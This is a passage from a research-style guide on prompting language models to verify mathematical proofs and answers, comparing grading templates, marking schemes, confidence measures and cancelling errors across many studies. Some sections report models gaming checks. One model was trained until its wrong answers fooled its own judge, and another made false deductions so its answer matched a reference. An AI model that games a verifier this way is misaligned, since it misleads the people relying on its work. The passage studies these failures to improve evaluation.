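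Ospanov and colleagues tested wording on harder material. They gave four models the 48 altered proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad under three published templates:

- MathArena's template shows the model an example of a graded solution and asks for points and reasons on each line of the marking scheme.
- ProofGrader asks for a score, a detailed assessment and a list of errors. It also mentions that a language model wrote the proof and that the reference solution is not the only valid one.
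- ProofAutoGrader has the sternest wording. It describes olympiad standards as extremely high and warns about solutions that "pretend" to be correct.

The table gives each model's agreement with the experts (quadratic weighted kappa) in a single run. The number in brackets is how many points too high the model's grades were on average.

| Template | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Kimi-K2.5 |
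|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 0.59 (−0.7) | 0.45 (+1.4) | 0.33 (+1.7) | 0.20 (+2.2) |
| ProofGrader | 0.64 (−0.8) | 0.46 (+1.6) | 0.36 (+2.0) | 0.24 (+2.1) |
| ProofAutoGrader | 0.52 (−1.2) | 0.42 (+1.8) | 0.32 (+2.0) | 0.19 (+2.9) |

The model matters much more than the template. Changing the template moves a model's agreement by at most 0.12, while changing the model under a fixed template moves it by up to 0.40. The four models rank in the same order in every row, and DeepSeek has higher agreement with its worst template than the other three have with their best.

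Some of the differences between templates are probably noise. When Ospanov and colleagues repeated the grading with the MathArena template, Kimi's agreement had a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs, larger than any gap in its column. DeepSeek's standard deviation was only 0.02, and its agreement was still lower under ProofAutoGrader when they took the most common of 16 grades (0.55, against 0.64 and 0.66 for the other templates).

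The sternest template, ProofAutoGrader, didn't reliably make grading harsher. Compared with MathArena's template, it lowered DeepSeek's grades by about half a point but raised the other three models' grades. The reason may be its scale, which allows only the four ratings from Luong and colleagues (7, 6, 1 and 0), whereas the experts used the whole range. A model that would otherwise give a proof 4 or 5 may round up to 6, and a harsher grader may round the same proof down to 1. If so, the permitted grades affected the results more than the template's warnings did.

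All three templates included the reference solution and marking scheme, so this comparison can't show how much wording matters when the model has neither. Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers without references and found the same overall trends under three different prompts. This suggests that the trends don't depend much on the prompt, but the verifier's accuracy still might. For example, a verifier could recognise correct solutions more often on easy problems under every prompt, yet have a TPR of 90% with one prompt and 70% with another.

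### Two nearly identical prompts

The clearest sign that wording can help comes from Qu and colleagues. They ran their five prompts on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems, using GPT-OSS-20B and a marking scheme each time. To compare the model's grades with the human ones, they subtracted each grader's average for a problem from that grader's grades on it, then averaged the absolute differences between the two sets. A lower average means closer agreement.

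| Prompt | Distinctive instructions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly; expect models to bluff | 1.57 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme, with little further guidance | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | Treat the scheme as advice; accept other valid methods | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Separate critical errors from justification gaps | 1.36 |
| ProofBench Strict | Follow the scheme; penalise omitted steps | 1.21 |

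The two ProofBench prompts share most of their text. The ordinary one treats the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and tells the model not to deduct points for skipping a step that another method makes unnecessary. The strict one tells the model to follow the scheme and automatically deduct points for omitted steps, though it also keeps a line allowing different techniques, which is hard to reconcile with the automatic deductions. These changes cut the error by 15%.

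General exhortations seem to have helped much less. The OPC prompt has the most distrustful wording of the five, warning that models hide their mistakes where they are hard to detect, but it did no better than the bare prompt. It also requires the model to follow the scheme exactly, so following a scheme closely doesn't guarantee a good result either.

This error measure ignores how generous a grader is overall. Suppose experts give three solutions to a problem 1, 3 and 5 points, and a model gives them 3, 5 and 7. The distances from the average are −2, 0 and 2 in both cases, so the model's error is zero even though it gave full marks to a proof worth 5. That is fine for the training Qu and colleagues had in mind, which only compares solutions to the same problem. The strict prompt ranked solutions better, but this result doesn't show whether it had a lower FPR, which is the main question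 for accept-or-reject verdicts.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ospanov and colleagues had 14 model configurations grade the 48 proofs with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and then with neither. Some models count twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. Ten of the 14 agreed better with the experts when they had both documents. The table shows averages over repeated runs for seven of the configurations, with the average over-grading in brackets.

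| Model | With both documents | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 (−0.6) | 0.40 (−1.4) |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 (+1.0) | 0.44 (−0.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 (+1.4) | 0.37 (+1.6) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 (+1.5) | 0.46 (−0.1) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 (+1.9) | 0.45 (−0.2) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 (+1.9) | 0.37 (−1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 (+2.9) | 0.18 (+1.0) |

The documents help the stronger graders because they can check the attempt against a known solution and see how many points each part is worth, instead of first having to work out what a correct proof needs. No configuration, with or without the documents, matched the agreement of 0.76 between the two human annotators.

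All 14 configurations except Gemini 3 Pro also gave higher grades on average when they had the marking scheme and the reference solution. So a marking scheme, which people usually add to make grading more rigorous, may well increase false acceptances.

For example, the experts gave one flawed geometry proof 2 points. Without the documents, Kimi-K2.5's average grade over 16 runs was 1.94, and its explanation listed several real errors, including a claim that two parallel lines were perpendicular. With the documents, it gave the same proof 7 points in all 16 runs. One line of the scheme gave credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle, and Kimi marked this as proved, even though the errors it had found without the scheme were in that argument.

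Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to phrase matching. Each line of a marking scheme describes part of the correct proof, such as defining a graph or applying Hall's theorem (a standard result about pairing people with items). A wrong proof that attempts the right method contains the same words, so a model that looks for them will find them. Grading line by line also makes it easy to ignore that later steps depend on earlier ones. In another case, GPT-5-mini gave no point for defining the graph because the definition was wrong, but gave partial credit for two later steps even though it wrote that they relied on that definition. The experts gave this proof 0. The model's average grade was 0.75 without the scheme and 5.62 with it.

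These cases are extreme because the researchers picked the largest gaps for each model. Their results don't fully support their description of the problem as one that affects small models and that larger ones avoid. Kimi-K2.5 is a very large model, and Gemini 3 Pro also gave full credit to steps that depended on a faulty definition, averaging 5.25 on a proof that the experts gave 0. Weak graders seem more prone to the mistake, but using a large model doesn't reliably prevent it.

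The test set probably made this tendency worse, because its flawed proofs are altered reference solutions and so share the outline and vocabulary that the scheme describes. A solver working from scratch might produce flawed proofs that resemble the scheme less.

These documents can greatly change how strictly a model grades. With its usual reasoning phase, Qwen3.5-27B graded nearly two points too high when it had them and very slightly too low when it didn't, and removing them improved its agreement with the experts. But in a separate test with the reasoning phase switched off, removing them moved its grades from 1.5 points too high to 3.4 points too low, and agreement fell from 0.36 to −0.11, which is worse than chance.

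The comparison doesn't show whether the scheme or the reference solution was responsible, because each prompt included both or neither. The required answer also changed, from points on each line of the scheme to a single overall grade, so some of the generosity may come from adding up separate scores. A prompt could avoid this by asking for one overall judgement even when the model has a scheme.

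Qu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reference solution when graders already had a marking scheme. The results got slightly worse for all three graders, with errors rising from 1.16–1.19 to 1.19–1.26. These errors were measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, so they show how closely the graders agreed with another model. Still, the result suggests that a reference solution adds little for a grader that already has a detailed scheme.

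A better scheme might prevent some of the matching. Qu and colleagues used schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro, which list claims that earn nothing as well as claims that earn points. One problem is to prove that a sequence eventually repeats, where each term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant. The scheme gives four points for showing that the terms stay bounded and two for deducing that they repeat, but it gives no credit for the deduction if the solver hasn't proved boundedness. A general rule could have the same effect by denying credit to any step that depends on a rejected one. Neither study measured how much such rules help.

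Unsolved problems usually have no marking scheme to give the verifier. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good one without a reference solution is a hard and open problem. A model could draft one, but if the draft describes an approach that doesn't work, the verifier will reward solutions for following it.

### Correct solutions that look unusual

A verifier that adheres strictly to a scheme or a familiar method may also reject valid work for being unusual. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Answer Key* with very simple algebra. To solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, most people would collect the terms and get 2x = −12, so x = −6. Doubling both sides first is unnecessary but valid, and gives 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then 4x = −24 and again x = −6.

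Three open models judged 360 standard derivations and 360 unusual ones, all correct. The unusual ones included steps such as adding the same term to both sides, or squaring both sides and then checking for false solutions.

| Model | Standard derivations rejected | Unusual derivations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

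GPT-OSS-20B accepted about 24% of the correct unusual derivations and about 28% of the incorrect ones. Caution alone doesn't explain this, because a model that was merely cautious would still accept correct derivations more often than incorrect ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli counted malformed replies as errors, which may account for part of the result, though they conclude that formatting does not explain the drop in accuracy. A test set of only standard solutions would have missed the problem, since the same model judged about 98% of those correctly.

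Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute this to the models comparing solutions with a familiar template instead of checking whether each line follows from the last. Training helped in some cases. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on worked explanations of valid and invalid derivations, it accepted about 95% of the correct unusual ones. But its success rate at catching a bad step in an unusual derivation with a correct final answer fell from 72% to 57%.

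Telling the verifier to accept unfamiliar methods and reject only a line that doesn't follow may not help much. The prompt in this experiment already asked whether the derivation was mathematically valid, and the models failed to apply that instruction to a doubled equation, which is plainly valid. The instruction is still worth including when judging attempts at open problems, because it is easy to add and a correct solution may look strange.

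### When rewording is worth the effort

These results conflict less than they appear to. The wording of the instructions and the material a verifier sees readily change how generously it grades, as the exam policies and marking schemes did. They have a smaller and less predictable effect on how well it separates good solutions from bad ones, which usually depends more on the choice of model. The ProofBench pair is the best evidence that a few specific instructions can also improve this separation.

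The verifier's written explanation is a good guide to whether it missed a flaw or misjudged the flaw's importance. If the model mentions the flaw and accepts the solution anyway, it has misjudged the importance. Gemini's "typing slip" and GPT-5-mini's credit for steps built on a bad definition are both examples, and a clearer rule might well reverse such verdicts. If the explanation never mentions the flaw, the model has nothing to apply a stricter rule to. It is then more promising to change what the model sees, as Kimi's two readings of the same geometry proof suggest, or to use a different model. Another option, covered in the next section, is to have the model solve the problem first.

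Any new wording should be tested on the labelled set, with the old and new prompts judging the same solutions. Only the solutions on which their verdicts differ help show which prompt is better. Suppose that, of 100 incorrect solutions, the new prompt rejects 12 that the old one accepted and accepts 3 that the old one rejected. If the prompts were equally good at catching errors, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The same comparison on correct solutions shows whether the new prompt also wrongly rejects more of them.

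Someone who tries ten prompts and keeps the best will overestimate how good it is, since part of its lead will be luck. The simplest protection is to choose the prompt using one half of the labelled problems and measure its error rates on the other half. The split should be by problem, so that solutions to the same problem don't end up in both halves.

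## Choosing what the verifier must write besides its verdict

A verdict takes one word, but most verification prompts ask for more, such as reasoning, the model's own solution, a quotation of the faulty step, a grade or a level of confidence. Some of these can change the verdict, because a language model writes one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Others mostly help the person acting on the verdict. Each addition uses more tokens and creates another chance for the model to produce a reply that software can't read.

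### Reasoning before the verdict

If a prompt asks for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons can't affect the verdict. So the prompt should ask for the reasons first, unless the model already reasons privately before it replies.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared output formats by having base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, check their own solutions. In one format, the model immediately labels the solution "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it assigns to "Correct" is the score. In two others, it first writes a justification, then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from 1 to 10, depending on the format. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the surviving solutions were than the whole batch, which is essentially the verifier gain defined earlier.

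| Qwen2 model | Immediate label | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Immediate labels look better for the three smaller models. But for some mid-sized models in other families, including Llama 3 8B, some versions of the immediate label didn't help or made results worse, while reasoning always helped medium and large models. Song and colleagues therefore call reasoning the more stable choice, and Lu and colleagues adopted it for that reason. The immediate label accepted only the top fifth of solutions by score, while a yes-or-no verdict accepts every solution the model approves, so selectivity may explain part of the difference between the formats' results.

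A larger comparison seems to favour short verdicts in mathematics. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 13 small models both with 10 tokens for a verdict and with up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. The short verdict was more accurate for 8 models on mathematics, and reasoning was more accurate for 8 on general tasks. Over all tasks, reasoning lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 89.6% to 87.2% and raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.5% to 86.6%.

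These verifiers could see the correct answer, though, and they were instructed in the short prompt to look only at the solver's final answer. On a mathematics problem, they had little to do except compare two numbers. The true labels also depended only on the final answer, so a verifier that rejected a right answer because of bad reasoning was marked wrong. The result is therefore little evidence about judging a proof without a reference, where the verifier has to work through the algebra and can't do that in ten tokens.

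Laddha and colleagues estimate that short verdicts give a nearly 800-fold saving. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the reasoning uses its whole allowance and that reading the prompt adds almost nothing to the total. Some newer models can't skip the reasoning. The study's three models of this kind would have used up the ten-token limit on reasoning before reaching a verdict.

### Solving the problem before judging

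Published prompts differ on whether a verifier should work out its own answer. The prompt for the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), tells the judge to begin by generating its own answer. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the verifier to inspect the existing steps and not to re-solve the problem, except where a single trivial derivation is needed. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to write their own reference solutions even when not told to.

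The best evidence for having the verifier solve the problem first comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026). Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, so only about 20% of its answers were right. Zhou then trained the model to produce answers that it would accept as a judge. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% but its accuracy stayed the same, so the training had only made its wrong answers more convincing. The next table shows how often the same model accepted those wrong answers under different instructions.

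| What the verifier had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Judge the answer shown | 91% |
| Recompute independently and reject if uncertain | 72% |
| Write "My answer: ..." and only then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve without seeing the answer, accept only a match | 1.0% |

The first and last rows come from 1,319 problems and the middle two from 128. The model could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the ability to catch the errors. Telling it to recompute wasn't enough, presumably because the solver's answer still influenced the calculation. Making it write down its own answer first worked, even though it could still see the solver's.

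A verifier that reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The verifier that was told to recompute had an FPR of 72%, so it wasn't working independently.

The same rule makes the verifier reject more correct solutions when problems are harder. It accepts a correct answer only if it also finds that answer, so its TPR can't exceed its own success rate. Suppose it solves 30% of a set of hard problems, and when it fails, it reaches the solver's wrong answer one time in ten. Its TPR is 30% and its FPR is 7%. If a tenth of the solutions are correct, its precision is 32%, compared with 25% for the earlier verifier, which had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. But it rejects 70% of the correct solutions instead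 of 10%.

Chenyu Zhou's results on programming problems are consistent with this. Zhou let verifiers choose among 16 programs for each problem and compared how often they approved the program they chose with how often that program passed hidden tests. An 8B model's approval rate exceeded the pass rate by 38 percentage points, but by 23 when the model first committed to its own solution. For a 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points.

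The size of the main effect probably won't carry over to ordinary use, because the solver had learned to fool this kind of judge and the problems were easy ones with a single number as the answer. In a repeat with Google's Gemma as the solver, the verifier that solved the problems itself had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on, while the Gemma judge that only rated answers had 256 tokens, so some of the gap may come from the extra reasoning.

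*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models verify answers to problems they can't solve. Human experts marked 1,200 model responses to 200 questions, of which financial professionals wrote 160 and the other 40 were existing questions on mathematics and reasoning. Models then judged the same responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table gives their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure described earlier), split by whether the verifier had answered the question correctly itself.

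| Verifier | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The verifiers were poor judges of questions they couldn't answer, and seeing their own wrong answer made little difference. The harm was clearer when they had to pick the correct one of two responses. Seeing its own answer lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong, and raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right. So solving first seems to help a verifier that can answer the question and somewhat hurt one that can't, but being unable to answer lowers agreement more than seeing a wrong answer does.

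A verifier can also reject a correct solution because it made a mistake in its own. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the hard problems in their study, the verifier's solution contained a mistake in 39% of false rejections.

Requiring the verifier to solve the problem first is worthwhile when the problem has a short final answer that the verifier usually finds. Anyone with an answer key can measure how often it does. The requirement is much less useful for proofs, because two correct proofs may have nothing in common to compare, and a verifier that finds a matching answer may stop there and overlook bad reasoning. For an unsolved problem, the verifier's attempt will probably be wrong or incomplete.

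Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, use verification to help a model solve problems, not to judge someone else's solution. They give the model an arbitrary answer, such as "1", and ask it to check that answer before solving the problem. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Checking a ball price of $1 makes the model write out both conditions, which steers it away from the tempting answer of 10 cents. The technique improved solving but required roughly 20–50% more output.

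### Quoting the first faulty step

A verifier can also point to where a solution goes wrong. In the fraction problem at the start, a useful rejection would quote "5x = 6x − 7" and add that the 7 should be 14. A person can check that in seconds, but if the verifier writes only "the algebra contains an error", they have to go back through the whole solution.

The verifier should quote the faulty step verbatim, so that a program can check that the quotation appears in the solution. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) has a judge quote from other models' working wherever possible, to keep it from inventing content, and lets the judge return an empty field when nothing is relevant. Allowing an empty field is just as important, because a prompt that demands a faulty step leaves the verifier no valid answer when the solution is correct.

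Models can report errors in text that has none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), model judges looked for errors in answers based on documents. They marked 73–80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong without the document, and 25–57% with it. Mathematics is different because a reader can often check a step from the text alone, but the result is a good reason to ask the verifier why the step it quotes is wrong, as well as where it is.

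On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 70% at finding the first error in a solution and about 90% at noticing that there was one, which suggests that finding the error is harder. A verifier can therefore be right to reject a solution even if it quotes the wrong step. Requiring a quotation gives an expert very little help with false acceptances, because the verifier has no faulty step to quote when it accepts a solution.

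### A grade instead of a yes or no

If the verifier writes a grade, the user can choose how strict it should be after seeing its results on labelled solutions. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 lowers each of the FPR and TPR or leaves it unchanged, and the user doesn't have to reword the prompt or run the verifier again.

In practice, the grades bunch near the top of the scale. Song and colleagues found that 10 out of 10 was the most common grade from every model they tested. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports the same bunching for 12 judges of chatbot responses, whose grades also changed from one run to the next. Bunching limits how much a higher pass mark can reduce the FPR. If a verifier gives full marks to 25% of incorrect solutions, no pass mark can bring its FPR below 25%.

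Grades didn't clearly beat yes-or-no verdicts in the Qwen2 table either. They did better for the two smallest models and worse for the other two. Song and colleagues used a pass mark of 8 and found that the best pass mark was similar across models, so a cheap model can help set it for an expensive one. They warn against assuming that the best pass mark for one task will carry over to another.

### Asking how confident the verifier is

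There are three common ways to get a confidence level from a verifier. The verifier can state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". Software can read the probability that the model assigned to the word "accept" just before writing it. Or the user can run the verifier ten times and take the share of runs that accept, which takes ten times as much compute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that stated confidence and token probabilities aren't interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

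A verifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. But a verifier that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is also calibrated, and its confidence can't help anyone decide which verdicts to double-check. A separate measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

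Token probabilities do badly on this measure for some verifiers. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they rise above 0.999 when the verdict is part of a structured reply. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the model writes it, which makes the next word predictable even if the reasoning is wrong. On three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was 0.32–0.49, so confidence tended to be higher on mistakes. *VERDI* instead estimates confidence from the written reasoning, for example from whether the individual checks agree with the final verdict. This raised the AUROC to 0.56–0.70 on the same models, and it reached 0.72–0.91 on GPT-4.1-mini.

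Most other studies measure models' confidence in their own answers, which may differ from their confidence as verifiers, and the results aren't encouraging. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared several signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The share of repeated answers correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, a difference well within the margin of error. On 50 competition mathematics problems, software could read a stated confidence in only three cases.

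Agreement between runs can also mislead. Gemini 3 Pro gave the proof with the off-by-one error full marks all 16 times. Repeated runs show how much a verifier's verdicts vary, but a verifier that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

The user can correct some of this with labelled solutions. If only 70% of the solutions that a verifier calls "95% likely to be correct" are correct, the user can read 95% as 70%. Like precision, the corrected figure still depends on the base rate. If 90% is accurate when half the solutions are correct, the same odds calculation gives 50% when only one in ten is.

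### Letting the verifier answer "cannot tell"

Human markers can often say that they are unsure. The experts in the study by Krumdick and colleagues could choose "Not Sure", and the researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure. Language models can also report uncertainty. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges attach an uncertainty flag and a short rationale to every label.

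Letting the verifier answer "cannot tell" keeps doubtful cases separate, so that the user can decide what to do with them. The verifier from the previous section would give this answer for 20% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 solutions with 10 correct, it would accept 16, of which 7 are correct, and answer "cannot tell" for 29, of which 2 are correct. The doubtful group therefore has a slightly smaller share of correct solutions than the original batch. An expert who reads it as well as the accepted solutions will find two more correct ones but have nearly three times as much to read. The later section on acting on verdicts covers how to decide whether the extra reading is worthwhile.

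Allowing "cannot tell" as an answer also makes it easy to overstate how good a verifier is. If the error rates leave out those answers, this verifier has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 14%, even though it accepted only 7 of the 10 correct solutions. A fair report would give the share of "cannot tell" answers separately for correct and incorrect solutions.

### Replies without a readable verdict

Sometimes a verifier gives no verdict because it runs out of tokens or ignores the required format. Krumdick and colleagues dropped one small model as a judge because its output format was too inconsistent. Researchers treat replies without a verdict differently, and the choice can change reported error rates considerably.

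Suppose a verifier accepts 80 of 100 correct solutions, rejects 10 and gives no readable verdict on the other 10. Of 100 incorrect solutions, it accepts 24, rejects 46 and gives no readable verdict on the other 30.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Used by | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | Lu and colleagues | 89% | 34% |
| Count each as half an acceptance | Zhou and colleagues | 85% | 39% |
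| Count them as rejections | Chenyu Zhou, for code | 80% | 24% |
| Count them as mistakes | Laddha and colleagues | 80% | 54% |

The FPR more than doubles between the third row and the fourth, even though the replies are identical. The choice of how to count unreadable replies hardly matters when there are few of them, and the best models in the study by Laddha and colleagues gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time. It matters more when long solutions make the verifier reach its token limit. In Chenyu Zhou's programming test, up to 12.5% of the judgements were cut off.

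The test should handle unreadable replies the way they will be handled in real use. If they will go to an expert, they count as acceptances, and the rates in this example are 90% and 54%. If the user will run the verifier again with a higher token limit, the test should do that too.

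## Errors that cancel out: right answers from wrong reasoning

A tank holds 240 litres of water and loses 15 litres a minute. How much is left after 6 minutes? Suppose a solver writes:

> 15 × 6 = 80
>
> 240 − 80 = 150, so 150 litres are left.

Both lines are false, since 15 × 6 is 90 and 240 − 80 is 160. The first mistake makes the loss 10 litres too small and the second subtracts 10 litres too many, so the final answer of 150 litres is still right. Mistakes that offset each other like this are called *cancelling errors*.

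A verifier that works out its own answer gets 240 − 90 = 150, which matches the solution's final answer, and accepts the solution, while one that checks each line as written rejects it at the first line. A verifier can also notice that 15 × 6 should be 90, treat the 80 as a typo and carry the 90 forward. The second line then becomes 240 − 90 = 150, which is true, so the verifier misses the second error and the first looks harmless.

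Accepting the solution does no harm if someone only wants to know how much water is left. But if the verifier is supposed to check that every step is valid, accepting it is a false acceptance. Comparing the final answer with an answer key won't reveal this error, and neither will having the verifier solve the problem first, because the two answers agree. *Answer confirmation bias* is the tendency to approve a solution's reasoning because its final answer is right.

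### Other ways to be right by luck

Cancelling errors are one of several ways that flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training that rewarded only correct final answers, and sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
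|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
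| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The tank solution is closest to a numerical coincidence. Correcting only its second line changes the answer to 160 litres, whereas correcting an irrelevant error doesn't affect the result, as when −5 is changed to 5 and the absolute value is still 5.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a physics derivation. The model multiplied two similar expressions after putting the same wrong factor into each. That factor could only be 1 or −1, so its square was 1 and the mistake did not affect the answer. If the mistake had been in only one expression, the answer could have had the wrong sign.

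Errors can also cancel because a solver already has the answer and adjusts its reasoning to reach it, rather than by chance. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Math had to correct a student's solution with access to the reference solution. It often left the student's first error in place and made false deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference.

A solver may also recall an answer from its training data. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer competition problems without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers on the AIME, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems on which it had written a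 miracle step, compared with 63% of problems on which its solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes, though some of the effect may come from the model's ability to predict what an answer should look like.

### How often it happens

Published rates of right answers with flawed reasoning differ widely. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B attempted 146 olympiad-type problems with a final answer. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 solutions (39.7%), so about half of the right answers came from flawed reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning.

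Yeadon and colleagues found far fewer. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In another seven, the error was in a side remark, and in seven more, the conclusion held despite the error.

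Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the task was to count the eigenvalues of a system that were below 14. The model's solution contained the false claim that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a flaw. Guo and colleagues counted logical gaps and unjustified conclusions, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing proof as an error unless the solver went on to write something false. The problems probably matter too, since a solver can often guess an olympiad answer from small cases, and most of the work is in proving it. The physics solvers were also newer. Newer models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but stronger ones seem to do so less often. On 32 questions chosen because Qwen3-4B's right answers to them had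 all come from flawed reasoning, Mang and colleagues found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

Annotators' rules can also leave it unclear whether the tank solution should pass. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) list calculation errors as flaws even if other errors may offset them, but they also let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer. One annotator could reasonably fail the tank solution under the first rule, and another could pass it under the second.

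Even with one rule, the labels are uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between language models, and the two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. Those who set the labels knew the right answers, so they may have missed subtle errors for the same reason verifiers do.

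These rates determine how badly a verifier does if it checks only the final answer. A verifier that always knows the right answer and accepts every solution that reaches it would accept 59 of the 88 unsound solutions to the problems from Guo and colleagues, an FPR of 67%. On the physics solutions, its FPR would be 22% and its balanced accuracy 89%. That beats all eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as verifiers without a reference answer, yet this verifier would miss every error in a solution that reaches the right answer. A test set should therefore include unsound solutions with right answers, and the results should report the FPR on them separately.

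### The VAIR experiment

The largest test of this kind comes from Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Their dataset, VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), has 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition problems, all with the original answer intact. They created the flaws in four ways:

- *Missing premise*: they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution uses information that the problem doesn't give.
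- *Shuffled reasoning*: they put the steps in random order.
- *Missing reasoning*: they removed an essential step.
- *Circular reasoning*: a language model wrote a grand-sounding argument that merely asserts the answer.

None of these involves two errors that cancel out. VAIR tests more generally for bad reasoning behind right answers, and many of its solutions contain only true lines.

Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, with six worked examples to guide them. A grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Two control sets contained 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers.

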